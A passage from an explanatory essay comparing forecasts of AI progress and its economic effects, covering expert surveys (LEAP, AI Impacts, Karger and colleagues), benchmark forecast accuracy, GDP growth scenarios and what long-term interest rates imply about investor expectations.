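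| Forecast by a company leader | Nearest forecast by surveyed experts | How the events differ |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: systems that find novel insights in 2026 | 60% for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | One modest result is enough for Altman's |
| Amodei: powerful AI in 2027 at the earliest | 23% of the panel will call progress by 2030 rapid | The abilities are similar, but the experts forecast votes |
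| Hassabis: 50% for AGI by 2030 | About 20% for AGI by 2039 | The experts' AGI has a cost limit but needn't make great inventions |
| Clark: 60% for AI that can build its successor by the end of 2028 | 8–20% for a tripling of effective compute growth by 2029 | AI could build its successor without progress becoming three times as fast |

The experts' views are compatible with Altman's, because someone could expect AI to find a few new theorems in 2026 and still doubt that it would help with one of the hardest problems in mathematics by 2040.

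Hassabis expects AI to meet his standard much sooner than the surveyed experts expect it to meet LEAP's, even though his is higher and should take longer to meet. His standard includes inventions like Einstein's, while a system could meet LEAP's definition by being very good at existing jobs. The cost limit explains little of the difference in timing, since computing has been getting cheaper quickly.

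Clark and the forecasters could both be right, because an AI that could build its successor might still have to wait for the same chips and long training runs as a human team.

### Disagreement within professions

LEAP found little sign that AI company staff were more optimistic than other experts, or that economists were more doubtful. When the institute compared the four groups of experts question by question, 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

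People within each group disagree widely, so someone's profession is a weak guide to their forecast. Across the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to differences between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty. The groups are fairly small, so the tests could have missed modest differences between professions.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. On questions where one answer clearly meant more progress, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' 69% of the time and predicted less progress 26% of the time. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of forecasts and more on 21%. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public thought 10%.

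Experts have become slightly more confident about AI's importance. In mid-2025 they gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would at least match that of a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press, and by spring 2026 they gave 35%. The superforecasters' estimates started lower but moved more. Both surveys came before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their most famous proofs.

### Will current methods be enough?

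Larger surveys of AI researchers cover some questions that LEAP doesn't. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches (building larger models with more data and computing power) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This result is evidence against expecting bigger computers alone to produce AGI, but it doesn't mean respondents think AGI is far away, since they might expect somebody to find a better method soon. What counts as a current approach is also unclear. Companies have changed how they train models since early 2025, and a respondent might regard the changes as part of scaling or as something new.

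A smaller survey from October 2026 suggests that opinion may have shifted. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods are enough, and 26% said they might be. The survey's wording differed from AAAI's, so comparing the percentages can't show how many researchers changed their minds.

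In the same survey, 22% said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. LEAP's median of 2050 is much later, but Cybernews defined AGI more loosely, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. The system doesn't have to beat top professionals in every desk job or meet a cost limit.

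More people said that AGI exists than said that current methods are enough to build it, so at least three of the 103 must believe that AGI exists without being sure that current methods can build it. They may have read the questions in a way that makes these answers consistent, but the mismatch is a reason not to read much into small differences.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about long-term progress since 2016. Its standard is high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Because this includes physical work, the standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

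AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered the questions in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. In 2016, the date was 2061.

| Survey round | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that every occupation can be automated |
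|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| Late 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns are hard to reconcile. An electrician's job consists of tasks such as finding a fault, pulling cable and talking to the customer. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do the electrician's job, so full automation of occupations should be possible by 2042, but the researchers put it 56 years later.

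The experts' answers about jobs and tasks may differ because people think of a job as more than its tasks, or imagine employers having to adopt the machines, even though the question is about what would be possible. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey aren't sure why either. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining both sets of answers, because earlier summary charts showed only those about tasks. A combined date would be more representative, but it would hide the conflict between the experts' answers.

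For the argument that AGI could soon make growth jump, the choice between the columns matters more than two years of AI progress. The same survey can be cited as evidence that full automation is coming within a generation, using the 2042 date, or that it isn't, using 2098.

AI Impacts has also asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and estimate the chance that it would make technology improve dramatically faster, for instance ten times as fast. In both 2016 and 2022, the median estimates were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

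Most of the surveyed experts expected that machines better than people at everything would speed up technological progress eventually, but not immediately. This fits the economic models in which laboratories, factories and slow experiments hold back even a very capable AI. However, the survey question was about technology, not economic output.

### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people who shouldn't have been invited. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see the newest models first, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal AI Impacts used to build its list.

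LEAP has the same difficulty. Of the 1,640 people on its full list of potential industry participants, 57 took part, as did 61 of 719 computer scientists. After the institute reclassified people by current employer, the panel had 76 industry members, 20 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The institute gives more weight to answers from groups that responded less often, and says this leaves its main results unchanged. Weighting can correct for having too few people from one profession, but not for a difference in opinion between two similar engineers when only the one who finds AI forecasting interesting agrees to join.

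The low response rate may have biased the results, but nobody knows in which direction. People who think AI will change everything may be keener to answer, while the best-informed people at AI companies may be too busy or bound by confidentiality. LEAP found only small differences between professions, which suggests that a different mix of experts wouldn't change the medians much.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

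So far, LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate progress on tests of AI ability. In Wave 4, from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

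The miss is less dramatic than it sounds, because luck could account for part of the jump. A reader noted in a comment under the post that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is therefore worth nearly seven percentage points. The earlier leading models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. But the institute cites its own earlier study, in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

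In Wave 8, the experts forecast how long the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success would be by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so the median forecast implied only 18 more minutes of improvement in almost eight months.

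In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Only 23% of experts had a central forecast of at least 90%, which the institute calls saturation. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, saturated. QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4.

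LEAP's definition of saturation covers only Tiers 1–3, so the announcement about Tier 4 doesn't resolve the forecast. A model that can solve nearly all the hardest problems should do well on the easier ones too, and 75% by 2030 now looks much too low. But Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of its problems. A correct solution gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so a score of 90% may have been impossible on the original version. The version the institute uses could therefore determine whether the experts who doubted saturation turn out to be wrong.

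These early misses are also not a fair sample because of when forecasts can be settled. A forecast of the record score in 2030 can be proved too low in 2026, since a record can only rise, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. Any long-range forecasts settled early will therefore be underestimates, even if the panel has overestimated just as many other things, such as how many taxi rides will be driverless.

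One-year forecasts avoid this problem. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by the website AI Digest.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
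| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores fairly well. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too low for two other benchmarks, and too high for a third. Their revenue forecasts were much less accurate, partly because the starting figure was already out of date.

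The AI Digest respondents were also a very different group from LEAP's. Most had five years of experience or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the survey doesn't show that LEAP's forecast of 2050 is too late. Somebody can correctly predict a model's score on a mathematics test and still be badly wrong about how well that score predicts its ability to do a whole job.

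## What economists and other forecasters expect for growth

Predicting what AI will be able to do is a separate problem from predicting how much faster it will make the economy grow. Karger and colleagues asked forecasters about both. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Their working paper came out in March 2026, and the abstract of the May version reports the same results. Coauthor Philip Trammell reviewed the theory of explosive growth with Korinek, so the team knew the optimists' case well.

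The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and could win prizes for the best explanations, but their pay didn't depend on accuracy. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (about 3%) finished, and the researchers then dropped 26 who didn't meet their criteria.

The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Only 35% were from North America, compared with 55% of those invited. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to the answers of experienced and North American economists, which lowered the growth forecasts slightly. They also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them are in the final sample.

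### The growth forecasts

Respondents forecast the average yearly growth of US GDP over two periods, 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, which the paper labels 2030 and 2050. They first gave an overall forecast that took every possibility into account, then conditional forecasts for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI can outperform people at most mental and physical work by the end of 2030, at no greater cost.

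The table shows each group's median forecast. For the rapid scenario, the brackets give the median low and high estimates. Respondents thought there was a 10% chance that growth would fall below their low estimate and a 10% chance that it would exceed their high estimate.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
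| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5%) | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth of 30% a year. Some individual forecasts were much higher than the medians, with about a quarter of the AI experts giving a central forecast of 10% or more for 2050 in the rapid scenario.

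The 2030 column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rapid scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, while the growth forecast covers the five years to the end of 2029. AI could therefore reach the level described after the forecast period has ended. Only the 2050 forecasts cover an economy that has had AI this capable for years.

On average, economists gave a 14% chance that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose the rapid scenario most often, compared with 47% for the moderate scenario and 39% for the slow one. The question's wording avoids LEAP's confusion between a probability and a share of votes. But respondents saw LEAP's early result of 22% for the rapid scenario, which may have influenced their answers.

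Economists' overall growth forecast would hardly change if they became much more confident in rapid AI progress. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% growth in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the chances above, these average about 2.5%. If the chance of the rapid scenario rose to 50% and the other two shrank in proportion, the average would rise to only 2.8%.

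### How big a change 3.5% would be

The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario is a modest acceleration from recent US growth of 2.4%. But most forecasters expect growth to slow as the population ages. Karger and colleagues cite two official long-run projections for the late 2040s, 1.3% and 1.6%, and the economists' forecast is more than twice as high as either.

It also assumes that a smaller share of adults will be working. Economists expect labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They expect labour productivity to grow by 4.0% a year, about twice its recent rate, which would be a jump but far from explosive growth.

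The American economy has grown this fast before, averaging about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, when the population was also growing faster. Even so, the growth rates economists expect in the rapid scenario would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast.

### Why capable AI might not bring a boom

Economists' most common reason was slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. Even in the rapid scenario, they expect generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

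Karger and colleagues also report that economists doubted whether energy supplies, chip production and data centres could expand quickly enough. Some said human labour would remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy (the weak-link argument). Others noted that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth.

Other reasons concerned forces that might cancel out AI's contribution, such as trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. These are good reasons to forecast low growth, but they don't show that AI's own effect would be small, since ageing, for instance, would slow growth with or without AI.

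Some economists also thought that very rapid progress could damage the economy through mass exit from the workforce, social unrest, war or human extinction. This helps explain why their low growth estimate for 2050 is only 1.0% in the scenario with the most capable AI.

Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecasts better than those for 2050. If firms needed fifteen or twenty years to adopt AI, much of the benefit would arrive in the late 2040s, which the 2050 forecasts cover. An economist who expects 3.5% growth even then has to believe that adoption will take longer still, that the total benefit is limited, or that something else will hold the economy back.

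*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a group it calls economic sceptics, who may accept that AGI is coming but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later. The median economist in the survey forecasts 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, which would hardly count as a transformation, and so is at the cautious end of this group.

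Respondents with the highest growth forecasts gave more weight to science. They expected that before 2030 AI would make breakthroughs whose benefits would far exceed any drag from politics or demography. A few doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure, since it is unclear whether production in outer space would count towards it.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Tom Cunningham, an economist who studies AI, argued in 2025 that people who predict a boom and people who predict ordinary growth mostly accept the same economic reasoning but disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this claim in their survey.

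Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, show how the test works. Both think the economy will grow 2% a year unless AI progress is rapid.

| What they disagree about | Ana | Ben | Overall forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% chance of rapid progress, which would bring 6% growth | 10% chance of rapid progress, which would bring 6% growth | 4.0% and 2.4% |
| The economy | 20% chance of rapid progress, which would bring 10% growth | 20% chance of rapid progress, which would bring 3% growth | 3.6% and 2.2% |

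The gap between their overall forecasts is similar in both rows. Only their answers about the rapid scenario reveal what they are arguing about.

Real forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. Ben may expect 3% growth but think that anything from 1% to 6% is possible. The researchers therefore measured the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in the economists' forecasts, counting both the differences between people and each person's own uncertainty. To divide this variance into four parts, they combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

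| Source of variation in economists' GDP forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from individual forecasters' uncertainty. Disagreement about growth is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about AI. The pattern is the same among AI experts as among economists.

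A second survey supports this result. In February 2026, LEAP asked its own panel a shorter version of the questions. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample. But the two groups of economists had the same median forecast for overall growth in 2030, and their median forecasts for 2050 differed by only half a percentage point.

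### What the comparison can and can't separate

The 0.3% is so small partly because economists expect rapid progress to add little to growth. Suppose Ana and Ben still give rapid progress chances of 50% and 10%, but both think it would bring 3% growth instead of 6%. Their overall forecasts would then be 2.5% and 2.1%, a gap of 0.4 points instead of 1.6. Because variance uses squared distances, their disagreement about AI would contribute only a sixteenth as much to it.

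In the economists' answers for 2030, growth in the rapid scenario differs from growth in the other two by an average of about one percentage point. Even if half of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it wouldn't happen, their disagreement would account for only about 8% of the variation. Because the economists said that AI wouldn't change growth much, the test could hardly have shown that they disagree mainly about AI.

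Some of the disagreement about growth is also unrelated to highly capable AI. Of the 16.1% for 2030, 10.5 points come from forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios. Two economists who disagree about tariffs or immigration would add to that figure even if they agreed about AI. The rapid scenario contributes the other 5.6 points, still far more than the 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

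The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, which creates another problem for the 2050 forecasts. In the slow scenario, one economist might expect progress to speed up after 2030 and lead to AGI by 2040, while another might expect AI to stall. If their growth forecasts for 2050 differ as a result, the method counts this as a disagreement about the economy, although they disagree about AI.

The researchers also acknowledge that two people can imagine quite different machines from the same description, because each scenario combines mental and physical abilities. One person might also picture AI that barely qualifies as rapid progress, while another pictures AI that goes far beyond it. They think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations suggest that most people understood the scenarios in similar ways.

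Cunningham may still be right about the wider debate. Some people at AI companies expect systems much more powerful than those in the rapid scenario, and the researchers say their sample may not include the most extreme views. An economist who forecasts 3.5% growth and a company researcher who forecasts 30% could be assuming different levels of AI capability. But Cunningham's explanation doesn't show why economists gave low forecasts even when they had to assume that AI could outdo people at most work.

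### Anchoring and the cap on high answers

The survey showed a chart of past growth beside each question, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have kept forecasts too close to historical rates. People often stay close to the first number they see. The researchers could test for this effect by hiding the chart from a random half of respondents.

Anchoring could also have raised some answers. An economist who thought ageing would reduce growth to 1.5% by 2050 might have raised her forecast after seeing the recent rate of 2.4%. The economists' overall forecast for 2050 is well above the official projections, so it isn't obvious that the chart made them too pessimistic. The chart is more likely to have lowered forecasts for the rapid scenario, where growth theory allows for rates far outside the historical range.

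The researchers also capped growth rates at 10% when they combined the forecasts into a single distribution. This stops a few extreme answers from dominating the variance, but it treats a forecast of 30% the same as one of 10%. The cap doesn't affect the medians, which are all below 10%, but the combined distributions can't show how likely respondents thought explosive growth was. This matters most for the AI experts, whose combined forecasts for the rapid scenario give at least a 10% chance of growth at or above the cap.

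### Did respondents accept the rapid scenario?

In the rapid scenario, no paralegal or administrative worker can outperform AI, and robots can do the full range of factory tasks. If firms widely adopted this AI and these robots, standard growth models would predict growth far above 3.5%. The economists' other forecasts suggest that many of them pictured people still doing much of the work.

| Economists' median forecasts for the rapid scenario | 2025 | 2050 |
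|---|---|---|
| White-collar share of the labour force | 20% | 20% |
| Workers' share of income | 55% | 45% |
| Labour force participation | 63% | 55% |

They also expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050. In most models of full automation, by contrast, workers' share of income falls towards zero.

One explanation is that economists accepted the scenario but thought laws, customs and slow adoption would protect most jobs for another twenty years. This was consistent with the instructions, under which regulation or social norms might delay AI's use. Another is that they didn't fully accept the scenario's assumptions about what machines could do. According to the researchers, those who departed from the scenario most often imagined faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

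An economy with very capable software but weak robots would fit the economists' forecasts fairly well. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all mental work free would raise output by about 19%. Spread over twenty years, that gain would add roughly 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, close to the difference between the economists' overall forecast for 2050 and their forecast for the rapid scenario.

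A clearer test would ask economists to forecast growth assuming that machines had already taken over most jobs. If they still answered 3.5%, they would be rejecting the growth models. If they answered 15%, their doubts would be about adoption or robots. The present survey doesn't distinguish between these positions, so it is much better evidence that economists don't expect a boom than that they think full automation wouldn't cause one.

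### Other economists' views

In 2025, the Clark Center asked its panel of leading American economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. Karger and colleagues summarise that the panelists broadly agreed AI will raise productivity, but most were uncertain by how much. The panel didn't give numerical forecasts, so the result is compatible with anything from Acemoglu's tiny estimate to a large acceleration.

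*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates growth from assumptions about AI instead of asking people for forecasts. In its model, AI takes over a growing share of mental work between 2026 and 2030, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 in the modest scenario, while growth reaches 15% a year in the extreme one.

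These illustrate what would follow from different assumptions, and the paper doesn't present them as predictions. The paper comes from Anthropic's research institute, though Jones also developed the weak-link projections with Tonetti.

The extreme scenario is closer to the survey's 3.3% than it appears, because that figure is a five-year average. If the economy grew by 2.5% a year for four years and 15% in the fifth, the average would be about 5%.

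### What long-term interest rates imply

Financial markets provide a different kind of evidence, because investors lose money if they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy or kill everyone. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, and little reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates.

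A standard equation for the effect of growth is

r = d + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, d measures how impatient people are, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. In that case, with d at 1%, the interest rate is 3% when growth is 2% and 11% when growth is 10%.

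Investors may also think a boom is possible but not certain. Suppose growth might rise from 2% to 10% after ten years and stay there. The table shows the resulting real interest rate on a thirty-year loan, using the same values of d and θ.

| Chance investors give to the boom | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

In 2025 the US government could borrow for thirty years at about 2.5% above inflation. A rate that low is hard to reconcile with widespread confidence in a boom. But if investors saw a 10% chance of a boom, the rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, which is easy to miss among the effects of government debt, central bank policy and demand for safe investments. Interest rates are therefore good evidence of whether investors think a boom is likely, but they can't reliably show whether investors think one is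 possible. Investors could also be wrong, as many forecasters of AI's test scores were.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) look at changes in interest rates instead of their level. They find that yields on long-term US bonds typically fell after major AI models came out in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had taken each release as a sign that a boom was closer, yields should have risen. The fall could mean that investors lowered their growth forecasts, or that they thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. But other news also moves bond yields over several weeks, and the models in the study were far less capable than those of 2026.
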